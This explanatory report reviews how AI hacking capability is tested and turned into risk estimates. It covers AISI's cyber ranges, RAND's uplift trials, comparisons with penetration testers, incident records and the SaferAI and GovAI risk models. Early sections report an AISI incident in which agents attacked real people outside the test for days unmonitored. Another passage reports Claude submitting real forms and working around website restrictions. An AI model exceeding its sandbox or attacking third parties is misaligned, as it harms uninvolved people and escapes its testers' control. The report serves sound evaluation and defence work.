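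The agents may have believed that the people they targeted were part of the test, but AISI's first report found mixed evidence on this. AISI replayed the scenario for a follow-up published in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and found that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The model may not have believed what it was told, but the result suggests that testers can't prevent such attacks just by explaining what is real.

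### How AISI changed its tests

AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Its general security monitoring had detected unusual data leaving the system, and nobody had been watching the evaluation as it ran.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By October it had made three changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Agents no longer get open internet access by default, and staff have to justify any access they grant. New monitoring can flag or block forbidden actions during a run. AISI also reviewed its test designs and now checks that each task is correctly described and that a model can solve it by the intended route.

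That last check improves both measurement and safety. An impossible task measures nothing, and AISI has twice seen a model take extreme steps in a task that was impossible or appeared to be.

Live monitoring can distort a score if it stops legitimate actions. If a monitor wrongly flags one command in 1,000 and ends the run each time, 63% of runs with 1,000 commands will end early. Blocking only the flagged command distorts the score less. Network controls avoid much of this problem because they can block every connection to an outside address without judging what the agent is trying to do.

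An Australian government guide, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), gives similar advice. It warns testers not to rely solely on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards. It also advises them to limit what an agent can access, give it login details that expire quickly, and practise shutting a test down.

### What a test loses without the internet

AISI had allowed internet access so that agents would have the tools an attacker would have. Irregular makes the same argument and says that some scenarios become less realistic without internet access. If a model looks weaker than it is because it was tested offline, a company could release it with too few safeguards.

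An agent without internet access can't look up the solution. A score from a closed environment is therefore better evidence of what the model can do by itself, but weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with it.

Restricting internet access matters mainly when a model fails. Both Astra models broke into Zero Energy without it, so the restriction gives no reason to doubt their capability.

Testers can recover some of the lost realism by putting copies of manuals, lists of known flaws and common tools inside the closed environment. They could measure the effect by running the same tasks with and without this library. If a model solved 30 of 50 tasks with the library and 22 without it, the score from a fully closed test would be too low. But the library contains only what the testers thought to include, so the test still wouldn't measure how well a model finds things that nobody provided,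 which is part of an attacker's skill.

Many real attacks depend on deceiving someone, so an evaluator who forbids deception will not measure how well a model could help with it. Simulated employees, like those in some of Irregular's scenarios, let a model attempt deception without harming anyone, but they may be easier or harder to fool than real ones.

AI companies face the same choice in their own tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October, after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. For dangerous cyber tests, closing the network is probably right even though it lowers some scores. Testers can allow for a score that may be too low by setting a stricter threshold, but they may be unable to undo an attack on someone outside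 the test.

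## Checking a test environment against the real world

Testers knowingly make a test less like a real attack when they cut the model off from the internet. Small networks and missing defenders also make it less realistic. To learn how much these differences matter, evaluators can ask experts to compare the environment with real targets, check whether different tests agree, compare models with people, try models on real systems, or compare scores with records of attacks. The strongest check would be to use test scores to predict results on real systems, then see whether the predictions are correct.

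### Expert review and coverage

Experts can judge whether a simulated network contains what a real one contains, and some developers already ask them to. AISI built its harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, and six security experts helped build Fudan University's tests. But people who help design a network are not independent judges of it. A tougher check would be to see whether experienced testers can tell simulated networks from real ones. No developer appears to have published such a check.

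Coverage is easier to check, because anyone can compare a set of tests with a list of attack stages. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes this comparison and concludes that current benchmarks do not cover every stage of an attack or of the defence against it. The paper proposes collecting real attacks that concentrate on different stages, turning each into a playbook, and building simulated systems that include everything the playbook requires. Irregular's attack trees are a version of this idea.

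Covering every tactic would still not be enough. If a suite had 86 tasks on one of MITRE's fifteen tactics and one task on each of the other fourteen, a model could score 86% while failing at fourteen tactics.

Some developers now state what their tests leave out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the capture-the-flag suite used to test Beam doesn't cover whether a model can keep its access to a network, find new flaws on a large scale, or attack hardened real targets. The report therefore calls strong performance on the suite "necessary but not sufficient evidence" that a model would help real attackers.

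A model's success at capturing flags is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to pose a real-world cyber risk. A model that can't capture a flag by itself may still help a person who corrects its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that benchmarks can understate risk because a model may fail at a point that a human could easily handle.

### Whether different tests agree

AISI has used both isolated tasks and ranges to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. On isolated tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the ranges, it did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

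The difference between four months and seven is smaller than it looks, because the estimates can only be as precise as the intervals between model releases. AISI measures the gap by finding an older closed model with similar results. If a model is slightly worse than Opus 4.6, AISI may match it with Opus 4.5, making it appear three months further behind.

However, DeepSeek V4-Pro also did worse on the ranges. It matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on isolated tasks. On The Last Ones it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it came out. The different token limits (2.5 million for an isolated task and 100 million for a range) probably don't explain the pattern, because AISI found the same matches on isolated tasks with a limit of 50 million. A more likely explanation is that long attacks require planning and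 persistence that short tasks don't test. If so, isolated tasks make open-weight models look closer to the best closed models than they are at complete attacks.

Tests also agree roughly on the pace of progress. Time horizons double every 4.2 months in METR's data, 4.7 months on AISI's tasks and 5.7 months in the Lyptus study that The Decoder reported. These differences compound, so over two years time horizons would grow 52-fold at METR's rate, 34-fold at AISI's and 19-fold at Lyptus's. METR's tasks are not attacks, so its agreement with AISI is better evidence that AI agents are improving generally than that AISI's suite measures hacking in particular.

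Irregular's results are more specific to hacking. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of simulated attacks based on incidents, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which multiplies the odds of success by 3.9. On FrontierCyber, which uses real products, the odds rose by a factor of 3.5. This agreement is encouraging because the two tests have little in common, although Irregular designed both. Scores for evading detection barely changed, which suggests that the tests do not all measure one general ability.

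Tests can give matching results even when they all share a fault. For example, few of them include a competent security team, and AISI says its evidence on the pace of progress does not show "how these capabilities will translate against defended, real-world systems".

### RAND's trial with chatbots

Comparisons with people can show whether a test is difficult in the way its designers think, and whether a model helps a person complete it. AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to run a randomised trial of whether AI models help people complete cybersecurity challenges. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted the challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half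 had no AI.

The challenges formed three complete attack chains. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

The lack of a statistically significant difference does not mean there was no uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and that 50% of the first group and 32% of the second completed the chain. The difference is 18 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 39. A trial of this size could easily miss an effect that would matter to a government. On the harder chains, almost nobody in either group finished, so the trial could hardly have detected anything but a very large effect.

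Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were also not significant. They would be hard to interpret even if they were significant, because AI may have enabled some weaker participants to finish. The finishers with AI may therefore have differed in skill from those without it, even though RAND assigned people at random.

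Counting the steps people complete is a more sensitive measure than counting finished attacks. *Script Kiddie Uplift* describes a study in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks that experts had divided into steps. Participants who had code from an AI model got nearly one step further on average. Aguirre and colleagues likewise found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. They think the AI gave people basic skills and the motivation to continue.

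### RAND's retest with agents

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND's staff used simple prompts without any meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process had stopped responding. People in the original trial had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours.

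The first result was accurate for its conditions. Participants used the models as chatbots, so they had to ask a useful question, understand the answer, carry it out and work out what had gone wrong. If they gave up at an early step, the model's ability to help with later ones made no difference. The trial measured what people could do with the model's advice, whereas an agent can carry out the steps itself.

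The result was misleading as a finding about AI in general. RAND published it on 28 May 2026 and the retest on 25 June, so the first result was out of date within a month. At AISI's estimated pace, time horizons would more than triple in the eight months between the August 2025 and April 2026 models. Some attackers had also stopped relying on chatbots before the trial began, including the criminal who used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations in 2025.

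The retest had no novices, so it is not a second uplift trial. RAND changed both the model and the scaffold, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code would help separate the two effects. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target. This saved it time and money, and it makes the result less comparable with the others.

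To measure uplift today, RAND would have to repeat the trial with agents. If novices did as well with agents as RAND's staff did, the uplift on the harder chains would be close to 100 percentage points, because almost nobody completed those chains alone. A novice might not notice that a process had stopped responding, but this seems a much smaller obstacle than those in the first trial.

Trials with people will always be slower than tests of models. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about the problems of such trials. The solutions it describes include shared libraries of tasks and test systems with recorded versions, which would both make it easier to repeat a trial when a new model appears.

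### Comparisons with skilled people

Hacking contests make it easy to compare an AI model with skilled people, but the result depends on when the scores are compared and who took part. In June 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in a contest of about 180 teams from technology companies. Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in two days and finished 39th. It solved no challenges in the qualifying round of DEF CON, one of the hardest contests.

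Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human teams in a November 2025 contest. Across all active teams, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams. Among teams that had completed at least one challenge, it was only 1.7 times as high, probably because many of the human teams in the first comparison were barely trying. Hack The Box sells security training and published the figures as advice to employers, so it has an interest in a striking result.

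Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) made a much more realistic comparison in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. Penetration testing is authorised hacking to find weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to test a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, and gave AI agents the same task. Most of the machines ran Unix-based systems and few ran Windows, so even these real networks differed from the Windows-heavy office networks that AISI wanted its ranges to resemble.

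Lin and colleagues scored each flaw on how difficult it was to find and exploit, and added as many as 8 points for its severity. The best agent was a version of their scaffold, ARTEMIS, that combined several models. It came second with 95.2 points, behind one professional with 111.4. A version that ran only GPT-5 scored 53.2 and beat five of the ten professionals. The ranking depends on the scoring rules. If only severity had counted, the multi-model version would still have come second, but the winning professional would have come fourth.

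Agents in ordinary scaffolds did much worse. GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex beat only two people and stopped in under 20 minutes, while the professionals kept finding flaws throughout their time. Capture-the-flag tasks tend to hide this habit of stopping early. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* points out that a clear goal pushes agents to keep working after a few discoveries. A real network has no flag to find, so an agent there lacks this sign that its work is unfinished.

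The agents also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that was accessible through a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS missed it. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw that no person found on an old server whose web page would not load in modern browsers, because they worked with text commands. A test environment with no graphical interfaces would not reveal either difference.

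Lin and colleagues also gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that it had missed and people had found. With the hints, it found each flaw in at least one attempt, so its main difficulty was probably noticing them. Liu and colleagues later saw something similar in their artificial ranges, where a map of the network barely helped GPT-5.5 but details of the weaknesses raised its score. This is modest evidence that agents fail for some of the same reasons in simulated networks as in real ones.

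ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals did. Each version reported 11 flaws, of which 9 were real for the stronger version and 6 for the GPT-5 version. Eight of the professionals made no false reports. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour and the stronger one $59, compared with about $60 for a professional. These figures exclude the cost of the researcher who watched the agents at all times and the university employee who monitored the network.

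Conditions in the study were still easier than in a real attack, because the university's IT staff knew about it and allowed suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Participants also worked actively for only ten hours, whereas a penetration test usually lasts one or two weeks. The models it tested are now old, and no comparable study of professionals and the leading models of late 2026 appears to have been published.

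### AISI's test of its own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search, using newer models, for mistakes in the settings of AISI's own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. The models worked on a staging copy, which had the same defences but no real data. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

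Staff tried three methods. They had a coding agent review the platform's source code, let an agent explore the staging copy by itself, and had a security researcher direct a model while approving each action. The second and third methods both uncovered a previously unknown weakness that let an ordinary user access other users' work. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route for less than £150.

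This is good evidence that the skills AISI tests in its ranges are useful outside them. The weakness was real rather than planted, and the attack required several steps in sequence, as in a range. But AISI tested only one platform, and it gave no success rates for individual models, so readers can't tell whether the models that do best on its ranges also did best here.

A defender's search for flaws also gives only partial evidence of what attackers could do. AISI's models had advantages that most attackers lack, including the source code, inside access and engineers who could confirm the findings. The code review was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or unusable. Sorting them took so much expert time that the code review needed more human work overall than any other method.

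False alarms take up a defender's time, but they can reveal an attacker to the victim. If a model reports 40 flaws and 4 of them work, a defender who spends 20 minutes on each can check them all in about 13 hours. An attacker who tries them in random order on a live system will fail about seven times on average before finding one that works. If each failure has a 10% chance of alerting the victim, the attacker will be noticed before finding a working flaw more than 40% of the time.

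A defensive search can understate the danger too. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that defenders often run their tools within a narrow scope or for a limited time. Lin and colleagues, for example, did not allow phishing. A criminal can deceive staff, attack a supplier, or wait months for someone to make a mistake.

AISI's exercise also provided some evidence about detection, which its first ranges did not. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of its aggressive behaviour as unusual, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials. Whether a company detects such an agent might therefore depend on which alerting system it uses.

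### What incident records can confirm

If tests show that models can carry out whole attacks, reports of such attacks should eventually appear, and they have. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public record of attacks in which the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of doing so. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and technology, built it to find out how much attackers use AI. By 17 November 2026 it held 289 reports.

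| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The number of published reports, shown in the last column, has grown sixfold since 2025. This is close to the 5.9-fold yearly growth in time horizons, which measure the length of tasks, that AISI's doubling time implies. The similarity is almost certainly a coincidence, since nothing suggests that the two should grow at the same rate. According to the record, it shows what people noticed and wrote up, which may differ from what happened.

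The record lists AI use as confirmed in 146 of its 289 cases. A confirmed rating requires a statement from someone like the AI company, the victim or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as recovered prompts. In 110 cases, a credible organisation inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code, and in the other 33 the evidence is weak. Only 57 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers.

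Investigators may also disagree about what counts as an autonomous attack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts described a case in November as the first in which AI ran every stage without a person. By the day after Google's announcement, *AI Hacking Incidents* listed 25 attacks that AI "ran on its own". Google may have required more, since its case included finding new flaws as well as breaking in, but a researcher checking a forecast of autonomous attacks would find very different numbers in the two sources.

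These reports can confirm that a capability exists outside the laboratory, sometimes before tests do. Five months before AISI reported that a model had completed The Last Ones, Anthropic exposed the state-sponsored group that had used Claude for most of its tactical work. Earlier models' failures on the range accurately reflected what a model could do alone, but it would have been wrong to treat them as a limit on what attackers could do with their own scaffold.

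Incident records can't provide a success rate, because failed attacks rarely appear in them. They also seldom show what the AI contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a trend in attacks may be due to AI or to something unrelated. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. AI could well be part of the reason, but the count doesn't show how attackers found the flaws. A rise in activity can also occur without a matching rise in danger. After developers repaired two flaws in the programming language PHP in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but Otto reports that most did not work.

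Someone has to notice an attack before anyone can attribute it to AI. A company with only the basic alerting system from AISI's exercise might have had nothing to report. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, the US Department of Justice found that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement, and many investigators never look closely enough to tell whether AI was involved.

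### How long this view will last

The essay is pessimistic about keeping even this much visibility. AI companies' logs are the most detailed source, and they made Anthropic's study of banned accounts possible. But attackers can avoid those logs by running open-weight models themselves, or divide an attack among several companies' models so that each company logs only part of it. They will have more reason to do so if open-weight models remain only four to seven months behind.

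If attackers move away from AI companies' services, the number of recorded attacks could fall while the real number rises. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 AI-run attacks in one year, 90% of them through these services, and the companies detect 30% of those. The companies will record 270 attacks. If attackers carry out 2,000 the next year but only 40% go through the services, the companies will record 240 at the same detection rate.

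Traces left on victims' systems may remain useful as evidence for longer. Dekel and Fakterman found distinctive traces in recent campaigns, and Google's analysts also found that automated tools were noisy. But better models may leave fewer traces, and attackers could imitate human habits. The essay recommends honeypots, decoy systems designed to attract attackers and record what they do. These records would include failed attempts as well as successful ones, but only from attackers who choose to attack the decoy.

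Incident records can make tests more realistic, even if they can't yet validate the scores. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) lists 154 freely available scaffolds for AI hacking, 14 of which have appeared in real attacks. Evaluators could run their tests with those 14 to learn what a model can do with tools that attackers are known to use.

### What a predictive test would require

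None of this evidence shows whether a model with a higher test score will do better against real targets. Evaluators could find out with a study designed for the purpose:

1. Define a population of real systems, such as the office networks of mid-sized companies, and recruit a sample whose owners agree to take part.
2. Score a range of models on the test, with fixed scaffolds and token budgets.
3. Record in advance how well each model should do on the real systems, and what result would count against the test.
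4. Let the models attack under supervision while the security teams respond as usual, and have judges who don't know the test scores assess the results.
5. Check whether the test predicts those results better than something simpler, such as a model's release date.

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on a chess test might also correlate with success at hacking if both improved every year. A useful cyber test should therefore distinguish between models of the same age.

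The study would need many models. If ten models' test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with their results on real systems, the 95% interval for the true correlation would run from about 0.34 to 0.95. With 30 models it would run from about 0.62 to 0.90. Results from a single network would also be weak evidence about other networks.

No published study appears to meet these conditions. The closest substitute is to compare the scores that Lin and colleagues report for three agents on both Cybench (the set of contest puzzles) and the university network.

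| Agent | Cybench tasks solved | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

CyAgent is a simpler scaffold that came with Cybench. The top two agents scored almost the same on the puzzles (their percentages match 18 and 17 tasks out of 37), but one scored nearly three times as much as the other on the live network. The agent with the lowest puzzle score came second on the live network. Three agents and one network are too few to establish how well Cybench predicts real performance, but the results show that it can miss a large difference between scaffolds.

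Much of that difference probably came from persistence. Lin and colleagues counted ten hours of ARTEMIS's work, while CyAgent stopped after less than two. A range that takes many hours might have predicted the live results better, but the study didn't include one. AISI may already have results that would help answer this question. It has tried several leading models on its cloud platform and regularly tests such models on its ranges, so it could publish each model's results on both.

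## From a test result to an estimate of risk

A prediction of how well a model attacks real systems, even a perfect one, is only one part of an estimate of risk. SaferAI, a non-profit, led the most detailed published attempt to quantify the other parts as well. In December 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) set out a general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

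### The six steps

The method starts from a formula for the losses to expect from one kind of attack:

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

It then has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into parameters. These are the four factors in the formula, with the chance of success divided further into the stages of the attack.
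3. Estimate a baseline, which is the value of each parameter when attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that testers can measure for any AI model.
5. Map the indicators to the parameters. Experts estimate what each parameter would become if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Aggregate the estimates. A computer draws a value for every parameter from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times, which produces a range of possible losses.

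The aim is to be able to say that a model with a given test score would probably cause more than a given amount of damage a year. A regulator could compare that amount with a limit. Aviation already has such limits. Murray and colleagues point out that American rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

The nine scenarios have an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments at one end of the range and a leading state's spies stealing weapons designs at the other. Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the set can't be used to estimate how often AI helps attackers in general.

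### One model in detail

In one scenario, a crew of about ten criminals with resources of around $1 million carries out ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a known flaw the company has not fixed, steal data, lock its files and hope for a ransom of about $100,000.

Murray and colleagues estimated the number of such crews by starting from all ransomware affiliates, the groups that carry out attacks with software from a larger gang. They assumed that there were 700 affiliates, that 200 of them were ten-person crews, and that 40% of those crews attack companies of this size, which leaves 80. If 40% of these both steal and lock data, 32 remain, and if 29% of those get in through a software flaw, about 10 remain. Their 5th and 95th percentiles for the number of crews are 1 and 40.

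These figures vary in quality. The 29% comes from a survey by the security company Sophos. The 700 comes from assuming that the three biggest gangs have 150 affiliates each and five others have 50 each. Sources conflicted on how many attackers both steal and lock data, so the researchers used the figure that was easiest to apply.

Three methods produced different estimates of how many attacks a crew attempts each year. The crew's working time would allow about 150. Records of successful attacks, combined with an assumed success rate of 10%, gave an estimate of 350. A crew that needed one ransom payment a month to stay motivated would have to make 400 attempts. The final estimate was 200, with a range from 75 to 500 and most weight given to the estimate based on working time.

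The estimate of 350 attempts looks too high. It assumes three to four successful attacks per person per year and multiplies by ten people. But most of the records behind it count attacks per affiliate, and the model treats an affiliate as a whole crew. If the records describe whole crews, the estimate should be about 35 attempts, which is below the range. The error is probably smaller than this, because the researchers assume that many affiliates are individuals or pairs.

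An attempt succeeds only if the crew completes every stage, so the chance of success is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance of completing a stage after completing the one before it. The table gives the main baseline values and human experts' arguments about whether AI would raise them.

| Stage | Chance without AI | Why AI might help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | The hardest benchmark tasks involve similar flaws | Skill at the easier tasks adds little |
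| Execution | 50% | It could bring weaker crews up to standard | Established crews already have the skill |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | Many small companies have poor security settings | Success depends mostly on the defender |
| Lateral movement | 65% | It could do hours of trial and error | Repeated errors could raise alarms |
| Impact | 80% | A crew that has got this far knows the network | Good backups can still defeat it |
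| Getting the victim to pay | about 30% | It could find more damaging data and write better threats | Company policy often decides whether to pay |

The first five values multiply to roughly the 10% that the researchers used when estimating attempts. The model treats each stage as either a success or a failure, so attackers who get in but set off an alarm count as successful at that stage, even though the alarm may make the next one fail.

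Multiplying the most likely values of all the factors would give a misleading total. The most likely number of crews is 10, for example, but there could be far more and not far fewer, so the average is above 10. The researchers therefore fit a curve to each expert's range. For quantities such as the number of crews, the curve's mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. Each run of the simulation uses only one expert's answers, so if that expert is pessimistic about several factors, the run combines those pessimistic estimates.

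### From benchmark tasks to probabilities

Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 cyber benchmarks and kept two. They rejected most of the others because these used multiple-choice questions or were marked by a language model. The two they kept are Cybench, the set of contest puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that people reported to software developers for a reward. They used the part of BountyBench in which a model has to find the flaw.

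One study ranked tasks by difficulty and described an AI model by the hardest task it could solve. An expert might then have to estimate the chance that a particular crew of attackers gets into a company's network with the help of a model that can solve that task and every easier one.

Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best agent with published BountyBench results that the researchers knew of had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest out of 47. These ranks add up to 113 and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the agent as one that could solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones, so the experts were estimating the effects of a tool rather different from the real agent.

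### How far the experts agreed

For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and gave a second set of estimates. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

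The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of crews, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI model became more capable.

Some of this disagreement concerned factors that no hacking benchmark measures. On the number of crews, for example, some experts argued that the main obstacle for newcomers is being accepted by a gang, not technical skill. One gang had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin.

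A few answers suggest that the task was confusing. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Another expert gave the same answer at every difficulty level. The researchers also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, as they should if they take their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38.

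Repeating this exercise for all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five roles, including a malware analyst and a specialist in defending networks, and had it reason through each estimate. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound because the model multiplies the factors, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

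The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same language model. They sometimes predicted that an AI model able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, although they had been told that it could solve all the easier tasks too.

### What the nine models suggest

With AI from late 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest in the scenario where an amateur diverts invoice payments. Expected losses were below the baseline in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies.

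The simulated experts explained the falls by arguing that AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues identified another cause. The simulated experts sometimes gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average, even where the experts expected AI to make little difference.

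The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider comparisons between scenarios more useful. But the narrower ranges affected some scenarios more than others, so even a ranking of the scenarios could be wrong.

They also estimated the effect of a hypothetical AI model that had saturated both benchmarks. Expected losses were again much higher. AI models have improved a lot since late 2025, so this hypothetical model may now be a better guide than the one that represented what was then the state of the art.

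### The comparison with nuclear safety

SaferAI's researchers don't expect their first numbers to be accurate. They compare their work with WASH-1400, the 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that first applied probabilities systematically to reactor safety. Regulators had argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. By 1966 experts had realised that a meltdown in a large reactor could break through those barriers, so regulators had to show that such an accident was unlikely enough.

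Critics attacked the study's estimates, and the Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor events rather than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island, the same year, developed from such events. Regulators later set numerical limits, including less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

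The comparison holds best for the benefits of writing assumptions down. Because the researchers published their calculation, a reader can find the doubtful step in the estimate of 350 attempts, which would be impossible with a statement that AI gives ransomware crews "meaningful uplift".

Estimates of cyber risk have less data behind them than estimates of engineering risk. Engineers can test pumps and valves thousands of times and record how often they fail, but failed ransomware attacks seldom leave a public record. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of data on harm from AI makes their models hard to validate. They suggest that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage would at least be easy to check against later losses. A smaller rise could be hard to distinguish from changes in reporting.

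The biggest difference is that attackers adapt, whereas reactor operators make mistakes but don't look for the easiest way to cause an accident. If AI makes one kind of attack more profitable, more criminals will take it up, and companies that lose money will improve their defences. The SaferAI models treat defences as fixed. They also leave out the effect of higher profits on the number of attackers, except where an expert has allowed for it in an estimate. A model of ransomware may need revising after a single police operation against a large gang, while a reactor study can remain useful for years if the design doesn't change.

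### Whether to ask for the total instead

Another possible criticism is that the method uses only Cybench and BountyBench to map AI capability to risk. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, but the ransomware model uses them to estimate whether AI would make victims more likely to pay. Many of the human experts found it hard to draw conclusions about payment from a technical benchmark. The mapping would also give the same risk estimate to two AI models with the same scores, even if one could work alone for longer or avoid detection better.

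A simpler method would be to show experts everything known about an AI model, including results from cyber ranges, and ask how much annual damage they expect. They could then allow for new kinds of attack, better defences and criminals drawn in by higher profits. This would also reveal any disagreement about the total. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, which the organisers decide in SaferAI's method.

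SaferAI's researchers accept that relying on two benchmarks is probably their main limitation, and they are working on adding cyber ranges, transcripts and incident records. But they defend their narrow questions because experts told them that these were easier to think about, and that a broad question could leave each expert imagining a different attack. Older research on expert judgement also supports breaking a problem into parts, although the researchers concede that it may not apply to this kind of model. They also argue that a single total would not show defenders which stage of an attack to focus on.

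This last argument is convincing, but it supports the detailed estimate as more informative, not more accurate. The researchers have not yet compared the two methods, but they would like to use both and calibrate the detailed estimate against the direct one.

### GovAI's model of computer worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) used both methods. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. A worm is a malicious program that spreads between computers by itself. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that destroy or lock data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017.

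Their risk model has three parts: how many attackers could make such a worm, how many would be willing to release it, and how much damage it would do. They concluded that the main bottleneck is developing an "elite exploit", an unusually powerful way to break into widely used software. They then asked what would happen if a study found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit within three months. The question described the result of an uplift trial, so respondents didn't have to guess what a puzzle score implies about attackers.

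In the model, this capability would raise the expected damage from the first major worm attack by roughly $1–10 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters, and 17 to 21 people answered each round. Their median estimate of the probability that an attack would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such attacks rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

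Both methods suggest a large increase, but neither is a clean check on the other. The model covers only the first major attack, while the survey covers all of them. The survey respondents had also read an earlier version of the report, so their answers were not independent of it. They disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are.

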